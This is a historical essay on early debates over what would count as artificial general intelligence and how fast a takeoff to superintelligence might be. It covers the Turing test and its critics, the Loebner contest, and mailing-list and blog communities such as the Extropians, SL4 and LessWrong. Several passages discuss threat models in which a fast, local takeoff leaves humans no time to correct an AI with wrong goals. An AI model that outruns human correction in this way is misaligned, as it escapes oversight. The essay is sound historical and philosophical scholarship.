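# Early debates on what counts as artificial general intelligence and on a hard takeoff

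## The two questions and the communities that argued over them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to learn and solve problems across roughly the range of tasks that people can. Narrow AI is competent only at the kind of task its makers built it for, such as playing chess or reading addresses on envelopes. Since about 1950, people have argued over two questions about general machine intelligence. The first is what a machine would have to do before an observer should accept that its intelligence is general. The second is how long it would take such a machine, once it exists, to far surpass people. Serious answers to the second question have ranged from hours to many decades.

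Academics did most of the early arguing about evidence. The argument about speed developed largely on mailing lists and blogs, where programmers, economists, philosophers and hobbyists wrote to each other in their spare time. Three of them come up often: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University; and Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who turned to building AI systems.

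### Takeoff and the words around it

A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual field. "Takeoff" is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. LessWrong, a community website that grew out of these debates, calls a takeoff soft if it lasts years or decades and hard if it lasts minutes, days or months. "FOOM" is slang for a hard takeoff. The LessWrong entry gives two reasons why a takeoff might be soft: the learning algorithm could need more than the available hardware can provide, or the AI could depend on feedback from the physical world, which arrives only in real time.

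Recursive self-improvement is the mechanism people most often propose for a hard takeoff. An AI improves its own design, which makes it better at finding the next improvement, and so on. The British statistician I. J. Good called this kind of runaway growth, in which machines design better machines, an "intelligence explosion." The term "singularity" is used more loosely. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge used it for the point at which superhuman intelligence makes the future much harder to understand or predict, but other writers have used it for accelerating technology in general.

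AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, separates these ideas and points out that a hard takeoff does not require recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvement of AI by human engineers may produce big enough leaps to cause a hard takeoff before recursive self-improvement does. Recursive self-improvement also does not have to be quick, at least at the start. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is "very likely" but still predicts what he calls a slow takeoff.

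### When it starts, how long it lasts, and where it happens

A lot of confusion comes from running together the date of takeoff, its duration and its locality.

The predicted date when AI reaches the starting threshold is nearly independent of the predicted length of takeoff. Someone could consistently expect human-level AI in 2200 and superintelligence the next day, or human-level AI next year and superintelligence forty years later. Evidence that AGI is close is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a hard takeoff.

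A takeoff is local if one project outgrows the rest of the world. In the alternative, many firms and countries improve together, buying and copying each other's advances, and none gets far ahead. LessWrong's entry defines hard takeoff as a fast, abrupt and local increase in capability, which leaves no word for a takeoff that is fast but shared. It is clearer to use "hard" and "soft" only for duration and to describe locality separately.

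In the best-known dispute in this history, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about FOOM at length in 2008. According to AISafety.info, both eventually expect very fast change. Yudkowsky argues that this change will come suddenly, from one self-improving system, while Hanson argues for a more gradual process spread across many participants. People tend to remember Hanson as expecting slow change.

Christiano's position depends on a further distinction, between continuity and speed. Growth can become extremely fast without any sudden jump. His "slow" takeoff ends in hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

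People cared about these distinctions mainly because they affect whether humans could control an AI. A hard takeoff leaves little time to notice that an AI has the wrong goals and fix them. If the takeoff is also local, nobody outside the leading project can correct its mistakes. LessWrong's entry lists Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec among those who preferred a soft takeoff as safer and easier to engineer.

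### Why the test affects the speed

Arguments about the speed of a takeoff depend on what counts as general intelligence. A takeoff's duration is measured from a starting point, usually "human level", so the choice of test for human level also determines when the takeoff begins.

Suppose a machine becomes as good as its builders at programming, can hold up its end of any conversation nine years later, and is superintelligent six months after that. Two observers could agree about all of these events and still disagree about the takeoff, because one who starts counting at programming sees a soft takeoff of nine and a half years, while one who starts at conversation sees a hard takeoff of six months.

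If takeoff runs through recursive self-improvement, there is also a substantive reason to prefer a threshold based on the ability to do AI research, and above all to write programs. In a 1951 remark quoted in the discussion of Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good guessed that the threshold between a machine inferior to a man and one superior to him "would probably be reached if the machine could do its own programming". This differs from the Turing test, in which a judge questions a hidden machine and a hidden person by text and tries to tell which is which. A machine could pass that test without being able to program or improve itself, or fail it for lack of small talk while already rewriting its own code.

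Someone worried about takeoff will look for a different threshold from someone who wants to know whether machines can think as people do. Yudkowsky took this distinction furthest. His "seed AI" is designed to understand and rewrite itself, and it might start far below human level. In that case, takeoff could begin before the AI had passed any test of general intelligence, and a test built around human-like conversation would be useless as a warning.

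### From Usenet to LessWrong

The oldest of the online venues was Usenet, a network of public discussion groups that Duke University graduate students Tom Truscott and Jim Ellis devised in 1979. It had groups on thousands of subjects, including AI. It had no membership to count, because anyone whose university or employer carried a group could read it and reply.

The Extropians mailing list was smaller and had a creed. Extropians wanted to use technology to overcome biological limits, including death. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, dates the list to 1991 and the magazine *Extropy* to 1988. Max More, born Max O'Connor in Bristol, was a philosophy student who had moved from Oxford to Los Angeles, where he developed Extropian ideas with Tom Morrow. Writing much later for Roots of Progress, he recalled that he and another graduate student, neither of whom had any money, had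 started the Extropy Institute. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, described the Extropians as computer programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians, with about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people checking the mailing list.

Those numbers are about as good as any, but the list's traffic varied widely. May (1996), in *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*, recalled that for most of 1993 the Extropians posted more each day than Cypherpunks, a busy list about cryptography and privacy. The managers tried ratings for posters and proposed quotas on posts, and by early 1994 May and another prolific contributor had left. Cromwell (1994), in *Does the List Have a Political Ideology?*, counted more than 340 subscribers that April, only about 80 of whom had paid, and put the daily volume at 3 to 10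 messages, down from 30 to 50. *Extropians List Statistics*, a weekly count that Wilson (1994) forwarded to Cypherpunks in June, showed 24 messages from 21 people. The list later recovered, and Goertzel called it "hugely active" in *The Extropian Creed*, a critical essay written after the magazine moved to the Web in 1997.

AI was one of many subjects on the list. Cromwell thought the list survived because bored readers could switch between subjects, which included mathematics, philosophy, cryptography, life extension, economics and space. Even in the official creed, *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) wrote that accelerating progress was leading to a Singularity only "in the eyes of some of us". He also favoured free markets and decentralised "spontaneous order" over central planning, and denied that any group of experts can understand and control a whole economy. Readers who accepted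 that had some reason to doubt a local takeoff, in which a single project outruns everybody else, though plenty of people on the list argued for one.

The list was also unmoderated, and people kept complaining about its quality. In January 1997 a newcomer told More that a noticeable fraction of the technically minded had unsubscribed. More replied that people came and went all the time, and that the Institute had no full-time paid staff to reorganise anything. In *To my fellow Extropians*, Atkins (2001) blamed newcomers and trolls for making the list almost unusable.

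Yudkowsky responded by starting smaller lists with rules. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, announced one for people who wanted to bring the singularity about as fast as possible. He approved each member himself, banned general futurist debate, and admitted that he would relax the standards for any millionaire who showed a slight interest. The next list was SL4, whose first email Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates to 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four". Yudkowsky held that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know, and SL4 was for the most shocking material, AGI above all. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, meaning that moderators would intervene and members should not expect to repeat basic discussions.

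SL4 kept some ties to the Extropians. Its chat room ran on the same machine as the Extropy Institute's. According to the chat page on SL4's website, a dozen or more people could be found there at any hour, and there was considerable overlap with the Extropian room. A participant's memoir, *My recollection of how this all got started*, names Goertzel, Hanson, More, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the cryptographer Hal Finney as big names of the period, though the participant isn't sure which of them were on the list.

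Goertzel's own circle overlapped with SL4 but was more practical. Goertzel (2002), in *Questions about any Would-Be AGI System*, used SL4's site to circulate a questionnaire for comparing AGI designs, and he later ran a separate AGI mailing list for people who wanted to build such systems. He told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he had privately preferred the term "real AI" before he adopted "AGI", and that community-building had seemed hopeless to him until about 2002. In 2006 he organised a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, with Bruce Klein, a futurist mainly interested in human immortality. A full conference followed in Memphis in 2008 and became annual. Goertzel wanted these meetings to be neutral about how to build AGI, and the researchers who came ranged from logicians to people working on mathematical theories of induction.

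In November 2006 Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning. An early snapshot lists 21 contributors, including Yudkowsky, Finney, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and several academic economists. The blog changed the form of the argument by letting two people develop opposing cases in long signed essays over several weeks, with readers commenting underneath. Hanson and Yudkowsky did this in November and December 2008.

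They stopped blogging together soon afterwards. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts to start LessWrong, a community blog where any registered user could soon post, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal site. According to the old wiki's *History of Less Wrong*, some of the first users came from SL4, and the site drew more than 15,000 pageviews a day at its peak. That is a far larger audience than the Extropians list had in 1995, even allowing for the difference between pageviews and subscribers. Activity peaked in 2011–13 and was lowest in 2016–17, before a rebuilt site revived it.

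### What survives, and who is missing from it

The public record of the Extropians list begins in July 1996, when the list moved to a new server and posts began to appear in an archive. During the list's first five years, subscribers agreed to keep posts private. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser judged that getting everyone's permission to publish them would be nearly impossible. He wrote that the private period ended in 1998, but the archive contains messages from 1996 and 1997. Much of what is known about the list's size in 1993 and 1994 comes from gossip on the Cypherpunks list, which kept its messages.

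This matters for any claim about who said something first. The earliest known uses of "hard takeoff" come from the first years of the open archive, as would be expected whether the phrase was new then or people had been using it in private since 1992.

Even the public part was hard to find for years. The site that held it blocked search engines, so none of the posts appeared in Google until Wei Dai, a cryptographer and former subscriber, put up a mirror in 2012. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026) now makes 130,000 messages by about 2,000 authors searchable, or 256,000 with the successor list included. A gap of about a year and a half remains between the two archives. The Singularitarian list is a worse loss, because its rules made every post semi-confidential unless the writer marked it public, and Yudkowsky offered outsiders at most a weekly summary with the names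 removed. The mailing-list archives also leave out the chat rooms, where the SL4 memoir's author remembers spending a great deal of time.

Participants in these debates have shaped what later readers see of them. Hanson's university page carries *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, a selection from a 1998 Extropians debate. It is much easier to read than the full thread, but it reflects one participant's view of what was worth keeping. MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, turned the 2008 debate into an ebook. Memory isn't a reliable check on these records. For example, a later version of LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* places the creation of SL4 "around 2001", a year after its first message.

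The largest gap in the archives is the views of people who never posted. Professional AI researchers had reason to keep quiet, since talking openly about human-level AI could damage their careers. Goertzel said he did not fully realise until the 2006 workshop how many of them had private AGI ambitions, and even research projects, that they kept quiet to protect their reputations. The archives therefore record what a few hundred enthusiasts thought about takeoff in great detail, but contain very little about the beliefs of the people building AI systems at the time.

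## The Turing test, its critics and the first contests, 1950–1995

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing was writing small experimental programs for one of the first working computers, at Manchester. His paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" He wrote that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", one would have to find it by opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He proposed replacing the question with a game.

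### The imitation game

The game begins with a man and a woman in one room and an interrogator of either sex in another. The interrogator knows the pair only as X and Y and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to cause a wrong answer and may lie about his hair. The woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth. Everyone communicates by teleprinter or typed notes, so the interrogator can't identify anyone by voice. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

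Taken literally, Turing's game has the machine compete with a woman at passing for a woman. Later in the paper, Turing restates the game with a man in the woman's place, and most people since have pictured a machine and a person of either sex, each trying to convince a judge that it is the human. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) treats the game as a thought experiment because Turing kept varying the conditions and never specified a controlled experiment.

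Typing also prevents the witness's physical appearance and abilities from affecting the result. Turing saw no point in penalising a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator may otherwise ask about anything. Turing's sample interrogator requests a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry. The interrogator also sets a chess problem and asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about thirty seconds the witness answers 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. Instant, perfect addition would reveal that the witness was a machine, so Turing expected a well-programmed one to make deliberate mistakes.

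Turing believed that in about fifty years, around 2000, people would be able to program a computer with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questioning. The machine would therefore have to fool interrogators in at least 30 per cent of games. This is well short of being indistinguishable from a person, which would leave interrogators guessing at random and wrong half the time.

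The storage in Turing's forecast comes to about 125 megabytes, some 6,000 times what the Manchester machine had. Turing thought existing machines were probably fast enough, and that most of the difficulty lay in programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He preferred the idea of writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. No program had met the forecast by 2000, and later forecasters argued over new dates, including Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor in a public bet.

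### What Turing claimed for the game

Readers have taken the game as a definition of thinking, as a sufficient condition for it, and as a replacement for the whole question. The paper does not support reading it as a definition. Turing raised the objection that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Such a machine would fail the game. He called the objection "a very strong one" and answered only that nobody need worry about it if a machine did play well. This fits the reading of the game as a sufficient condition, since passing is strong evidence of thinking but failing is only weak evidence against it.

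*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) quotes a 1952 BBC discussion in which Turing said that asking whether a machine could pass the test was not the same as asking whether machines think, but seemed "near enough for our present purposes". He is probably best described as replacing the original question, which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a clearer one that he thought people could make progress on.

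In *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, Whitby complains that commentators turned a game into an operational definition, and says that Turing was always careful to call it a game. That is not quite right, because Turing wrote "our test" several times in the 1950 paper. But Whitby is right that the paper does not offer a measuring instrument, and that the test has a serious defect when used as one. The result is all or nothing, with no indication of what a partial success would mean.

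Turing's friend Robin Gandy, a mathematical logician, remembered *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* as propaganda more than as a contribution to philosophy. Turing giggled as he read passages aloud, but he wanted people to take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently. That aim helps to explain why the test's rules are so loose. He also forecast that opinion would change so much by the end of the century that educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

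### Consciousness, Lovelace and the other objections

Turing replied to nine objections. He briskly answered the objection that God gives souls only to people, but took the one based on extrasensory perception surprisingly seriously. He called the statistical evidence for telepathy "overwhelming" and suggested putting the competitors in a telepathy-proof room.

Another objection, still raised today, comes from mathematical logic. Results by Gödel, Turing and others show that for any digital computer there are questions it will answer wrongly or never answer at all. Turing replied that nobody had proved people free of similar limits. He added that a person who finds a question one machine can't answer has beaten only that machine, and that a cleverer machine might be able to answer it.

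The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson raised the objection from consciousness in a 1949 lecture. He would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that this standard, applied strictly, leads to solipsism, because you could be certain that a machine thinks only by being that machine, and certain that another person thinks only by being that person. In practice, he wrote, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

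Turing then asked what Jefferson would say about a machine that could defend its sonnet. An examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in Shakespeare's line, and the machine replies that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. Examiners already use oral questions like these to find out whether students understand something or have only memorised it. Turing thought such answers would persuade most people to give up the objection. He accepted that there was a mystery about consciousness, but didn't think it had to be solved before answering the paper's question. His reply shows only that people apply a looser standard to each other than Jefferson applied to machines. Someone who thinks that brains give independent grounds for believing other people are conscious can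 reject his argument, as Searle later did.

Ada Lovelace supplied the objection that people repeat most often. In 1842 she wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. One of Turing's several answers was that machines constantly surprised him, often because he had calculated carelessly. A critic might reply that the surprise came from his own mind and did the machine no credit. Turing responded that people undervalue the work of deriving a fact's consequences because they tend to assume that anyone who knows the fact also knows everything that follows from it.

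His better answer was that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant" of what is happening inside it, so it is odd to insist that the machine does only what somebody knew how to order. He also compared minds to atomic piles. The disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away in a pile below critical size and grows in a larger one. Most human minds, he thought, are subcritical, because an idea put to them produces less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical and build a whole theory out of it. He asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine, and admitted that the analogy was not an argument. Elsewhere in the paper he wrote that a machine might help to write its own programs in "the near future". These passages are about as close as the 1950 paper comes to discussing takeoff.

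### ELIZA, PARRY and the judges

Turing said little about the judge beyond the word "average", but the first conversational programs showed how much the test's result depends on who is judging.

In 1965 Joseph Weizenbaum at MIT developed ELIZA, whose best-known version played a psychotherapist. The philosopher Ned Block described how it works in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). The program looks for keywords, which Weizenbaum ranked. "Father" outranks "everybody", so a user who types that her father is afraid of everybody gets a stock question about what else comes to mind when she thinks of her father. The program also swaps pronouns, so a complaint about "you" comes back as a question about "I". It saves sentences containing "my" and brings one back when the latest input has no keyword. Otherwise, it prints an all-purpose remark. The program takes only about two hundred lines of BASIC,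 yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. According to Block, it rarely fooled people for long if they had set out to explore what it could do.

Kenneth Colby's program PARRY imitated a paranoid patient. It was perhaps the first program to face a controlled experiment based on Turing's game, according to the computer scientist Stuart Shieber in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). In 1972 Colby and his colleagues gave psychiatrists transcripts of typed conversations, some with PARRY and some with real paranoid patients, and asked them to pick out the simulation. The psychiatrists did no better than chance.

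These judges were experts, so PARRY's role, rather than their inexperience, explains the result. Paranoid patients often ignore a question or answer a different one, so PARRY's failures to understand looked like symptoms. Weizenbaum mocked the result by announcing a program that modelled infantile autism. It did not respond at all, and it ran on an ordinary typewriter with no computer attached. The psychiatrists reading the transcripts also couldn't ask follow-up questions, although Turing's game depends on free questioning to be a strong test.

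A pass therefore depends on the judge and the rules as well as the machine. In the most famous philosophical attacks on the test, which don't rely on this weakness, John Searle and Block each imagined a machine that answered too well for any judge to catch, and argued that it would still lack understanding or intelligence.

### Searle's Chinese room

In *The Chinese Room*, Searle (1980), a philosopher at Berkeley, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and sees only meaningless squiggles. The rules tell him how to match one set of squiggles with another by their shapes and which ones to pass out in return. Unknown to him, the people outside are sending in questions and receiving excellent answers, so he passes a Turing test in Chinese without understanding the questions or his answers.

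In the room, Searle manipulates symbols by formal rules, which is all a computer does when it runs a program, and he does not come to understand Chinese. He argued that running a program, no matter which one, therefore cannot be enough for understanding. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, concluded that anything that produces a mind must have causal powers equal to those of a brain. He left open whether people could build such a thing, but denied that they could do it just by writing programs.

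The best reply is what Searle called the systems reply. The man in the room is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and nobody claimed that the processor understands Chinese. If anything does, it is the whole system of man, rules, paper and stored symbols. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the steps in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this assumes that a person understands whatever any process running in his head understands, which is the point in dispute. If the rules were rich enough to answer any question, the memorised process would have opinions and a life story that the man knew nothing about, so it is not obvious that his failure to understand Chinese would show that the process didn't understand it either.

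Neither side has an argument that ought to convince the other. Searle's argument does seem to have little bearing on what machines can do, because he assumes from the start that the machine's answers are perfect. A machine that understood nothing in his sense could still prove theorems or write a better version of its own program.

### Block's stored conversations

Block also wanted to show that good answers are not enough for intelligence, but his machine is much simpler than a person following a book of rules. He first improved the test by removing human judges from the definition, since they can be gullible or prejudiced against a machine's style. His version defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, he argued, no intelligence.

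Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies. The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is very large but finite. A large team of programmers goes through them and keeps those in which the second speaker's lines make sense, perhaps by asking what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. According to Block, this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and all the cleverness in its answers belongs to the programmers.

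Block compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The man's games look brilliant to anyone who doesn't know how he chooses his moves. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on how the system produces it, a doctrine Block called psychologism.

Block estimated the number of conversations as follows. The psychologist George Miller had put the number of grammatical English sentences of twenty words at about 10³⁰. Suppose, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

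(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

Block pointed out that a branching tree would avoid much duplication, because the machine needs only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types fifty of the hundred sentences, the count falls to (10¹⁵)⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰. This is still impractical, since the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, got a still larger number by allowing longer turns. With up to 500 characters and a common vocabulary of 10,000 words, plus a few invented ones, he estimated about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs on a single turn. Fifty exchanges give more than 10¹⁸³⁰⁰ paths. (He printed 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, an arithmetical slip that makes no difference.)

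Block replied that these numbers don't matter, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in every possible world, including those with room for the tape. He also speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible, so that the tape could fit in a volume the size of a human head. In *There can be no Turing-Test--passing memorizing machines*, Shieber (2014) used the limits on how much information a region of space-time can hold and transmit to calculate how long a test such a machine could pass. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (Shieber, 2015) gives the answer as a few seconds at most.

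Both of them can be right. Block's machine refutes anyone who defines intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly, but Turing offered no such definition. Shieber has shown that a real machine that passes an hour-long test cannot be working from a complete list of memorised conversations. Block suggested that a smaller store of conversations combined with ELIZA-style tricks might be enough, since ordinary people ramble and lose the thread. That is a claim about engineering, so McDermott was justified in asking to see the program. He pointed out that nobody had come close to shrinking the store of conversations without solving the hard problems of AI along the way.

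McDermott also doubted that the table would be unintelligent even if it existed. Suppose scientists write a program that models a human mind. Programmers routinely speed up software by computing results in advance and storing them. If they did this for every possible input over an hour, the result would be Block's table. Anyone who credited the original program with thoughts would then have to explain at which stage of the optimisation the thoughts disappeared. Block could reply that they disappeared when the machine stopped working out its answers and only looked them up. People's intuitions differ on this, and a table that could never exist isn't a good guide to which intuition to trust.

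### French's seagulls

Robert French, a cognitive scientist, accepted Turing's philosophical claim that a machine that passed the test would be intelligent. He disputed the practical claim because he thought a competent judge could expose any machine that had not lived a human life. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) illustrates this with a parable about an island where the only flying things are seagulls. Two philosophers there fail to define flight, so they agree to certify something as flying only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets and bats all fail. French thought that Turing's test was a test of human intelligence in the same way that the radar test was a test of seagull flight.

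He backed this up with questions that he called subcognitive, because the answers depend on associations that people form without noticing. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". French's judge measures such effects in a sample of people the day before the test. She then gives the same task to both candidates and picks as human the one whose results are closer to the sample's average.

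French then turned to ordinary-looking questions, since someone might object that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence. For example, on a scale of 0 to 10, how plausible is "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear? Most English speakers find the cereal name awful and the bear's name rather sweet. Neither word is in the dictionary, and the reactions come from half-conscious associations with "ugly", "blob", "snugly" and "cuddly". He also proposed questions that use only familiar words, such as rating dry leaves as hiding places or purses as weapons.

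French thought that no rule could exclude such questions without reducing the test to trivia. Turing's own exchange about the summer's day and the winter's day depends on the same kind of association. French also argued that a typed conversation can't really hide the body. A being just like us but with eyes on its knees would experience crawling, long trousers and crowded hallways differently, and enough questions would reveal the difference.

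One reply is that Turing had already conceded most of this when he said that a thinking machine might fail the test. French showed how much this concession weakens the test. An AI could be extremely capable and still fail every time, so the test is a poor way to find out whether general intelligence has arrived. It also ignores degrees of intelligence, although French thought it plain that dogs are more intelligent than sparrows and less intelligent than children.

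A more direct reply is that machines might pick up human associations from what people write. An early program called PMI-IR scored how strongly two words are associated by how often they occur together in text. French and Labiouse, in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, compared its ratings with people's. Asked what lawyers resemble, people rated slimeballs and sharks among the best matches and telephones among the worst, while PMI-IR put computers, cats and telephones at the top and slimeballs near the bottom. Simple co-occurrence counts clearly failed, but this doesn't show that a better method would fail on the same text. Language models that learned largely from text have since passed five-minute versions of the test, which is strong evidence against French's prediction for ordinary judges.

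French's judge, though, arrives with survey results for fifty to a hundred questions, while Turing's forecast was about an average interrogator with five minutes. A machine could therefore fulfil the forecast and still fail French's version of the test.

### Harnad's robot

The psychologist Stevan Harnad agreed with Turing that machines should be judged by their performance, but thought typed conversation was too small a part of it. Under his 1991 definition of the "Total Turing Test", which McDermott quotes, a candidate has to be a robot, because it must be able to do everything that real people can do "in the real world of objects and people", and people must not be able to tell the difference.

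His reason was what he called the symbol grounding problem. If a system has nothing but symbols, looking up the meaning of one leads only to more symbols, as with someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Some symbols have to connect to things through seeing, handling and moving. Harnad thought Searle's argument worked against a system that only manipulated symbols but not against a robot, because a man following written rules does not duplicate what the robot's cameras and limbs do. Harnad also objected to talk of fooling people. *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (1992) treats indistinguishability as a scientific criterion for whether researchers have reproduced human abilities.

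Turing had given a partial answer to this in 1950, when he wrote that nobody need be too concerned about a child machine's legs and eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to show that education needs only some means of communication in both directions. Harnad could fairly respond that Keller had hands and a sense of touch. French's argument is harder for Harnad to answer. If typed questions can reveal where a creature's eyes are, then a demanding typed test already probes the effects of having a body, and adding a robot achieves little.

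McDermott also objected on practical grounds that nobody had said who the judges would be, or whether the robots would know they were in a contest. A judge at a party of people and robots could identify the robots by noticing who never went to the bathroom. Harnad's version therefore makes the seagull problem worse. It might be a good standard for explaining human beings, but as a test of general intelligence it would reject machines for lacking human bodies and habits.

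### The 1991 Loebner contest

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, put up money for a contest held on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston. The organisers billed it as the first real administration of the Turing test. The philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired the committee, which also included Weizenbaum and the philosopher W. V. Quine. The best program that day would win $1,500, and Loebner reportedly set aside $100,000 for the first program to pass an unrestricted test.

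Shieber, who served as a referee, reported that the committee knew no existing program had the slightest chance at Turing's own game, so it added two rules. The judges had to stay on a single topic declared for each program and each human, and they had to talk as they would with any other person, without "trickery or guile". The committee recruited the judges and the human participants through a newspaper advertisement, and chose people with no special knowledge of computers.

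Ten judges were to spend about fifteen minutes with each of six programs and four humans. Rented computers failed, the contest started nearly two hours late, and only two of the humans could take part. To meet press deadlines, the organisers cut each conversation to about seven minutes. Each judge then ranked all eight participants from least to most human, and these rankings decided the prize. The judges also drew a line across their rankings where they thought the humans began, which showed which participants they had misjudged.

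On average, the judges ranked both humans above all six programs. The winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, had the topic "whimsical conversation", and five of the ten judges classified it as human. A program by Colby about troubled relationships fooled two judges, and a simulated seven-year-old fooled one, for a total of eight errors in sixty verdicts on programs. By Shieber's count, three judges also mistook a human, Cynthia Clay, for a computer. She was talking about Shakespeare, and at least one of those judges thought no human could know so much about the subject.

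Weintraub's program beat Turing's forecast by nine years, fooling half the judges in seven minutes when Turing had predicted only 30 per cent in five. But it was a poor program. It answered words such as "weather" with stock remarks, or repeated the judge's own sentence with the pronouns switched. Its reply came out garbled when a judge ended a sentence with "aren't you?"

Shieber's explanation is that "whimsical conversation" is a style rather than a topic, and that a non sequitur counts as a success in it. He named the strategy "PARRY's finesse", after the program whose failures had looked like paranoia. The ban on trickery protected the strategy further. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, then suggested repeating a question several times, but the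 rules forbade both. Shieber thought Weintraub had found an elegant loophole and fully deserved to win.

Having only two humans among the participants may have added an error or two. The committee had told the judges that at least two participants were human and at least two were programs, so a judge who followed the instructions and mistook one of the humans for a program had to mistake a program for a human. Robert Epstein, the psychologist who organised the event, replied that this could have forced an error in only two cases. Most of the eight errors would remain, so the rules and the choice of topic matter more.

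Restricting the topic still left the task poorly defined. The referees could not agree on whether a question about marmosets in the Washington zoo was about Washington. When Clay was asked why people called Mario Cuomo, the governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson", the referees wondered whether she was still discussing Shakespeare. Turing had chosen conversation because it can cover any subject. A restricted contest lacks that range, so his reason for taking a pass as evidence of intelligence no longer applies.

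### The case against trying to pass

Shieber did not disagree with Turing, but he thought the prize was a mistake. He argued that a technology prize works when its purpose is clear and the task is just beyond current ability. His example was the prize for human-powered flight that Henry Kremer set up in 1959 and a team won in 1977. He then imagined a similar prize in 1492, awarded every year. A man with springs on his shoes wins the first contest. Nobody has time to invent the aerofoil before the next one, so everyone builds bigger springs. Twenty-five years later, the head of the committee announces that human-powered flight has made little progress.

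The last line was aimed at Epstein, who had said much the same about AI since ELIZA. Shieber thought the useful research of those years, on problems such as how language works, would not show up in such a contest. He wanted Loebner to reward individual discoveries instead, and only in years that produced a good one. In a postscript, Shieber reported that Weintraub won again in December 1992, with "men vs. women" as his supposed topic, and that three programs had entered, down from six.

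The organisers lifted the restrictions on topic and trickery in 1995, which addressed one complaint about the contest but not the larger one. That March, Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, attacked the contest on Usenet as an unproductive publicity exercise and offered $100 to the first person who could get Loebner to revoke the prize. Loebner pointed out that the contest would end when somebody won the grand prize, so the winner would also earn Minsky's $100. He began describing Minsky as a co-sponsor.

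People on Usenet were also growing impatient with the test. *Twelve reasons to toss the Turing test*, an undated post to the group comp.ai.philosophy, complained that people used the name for anything from five-minute typed exchanges to unobservable inner states. It added that AI researchers work on particular practical problems rather than entering candidates for the test.

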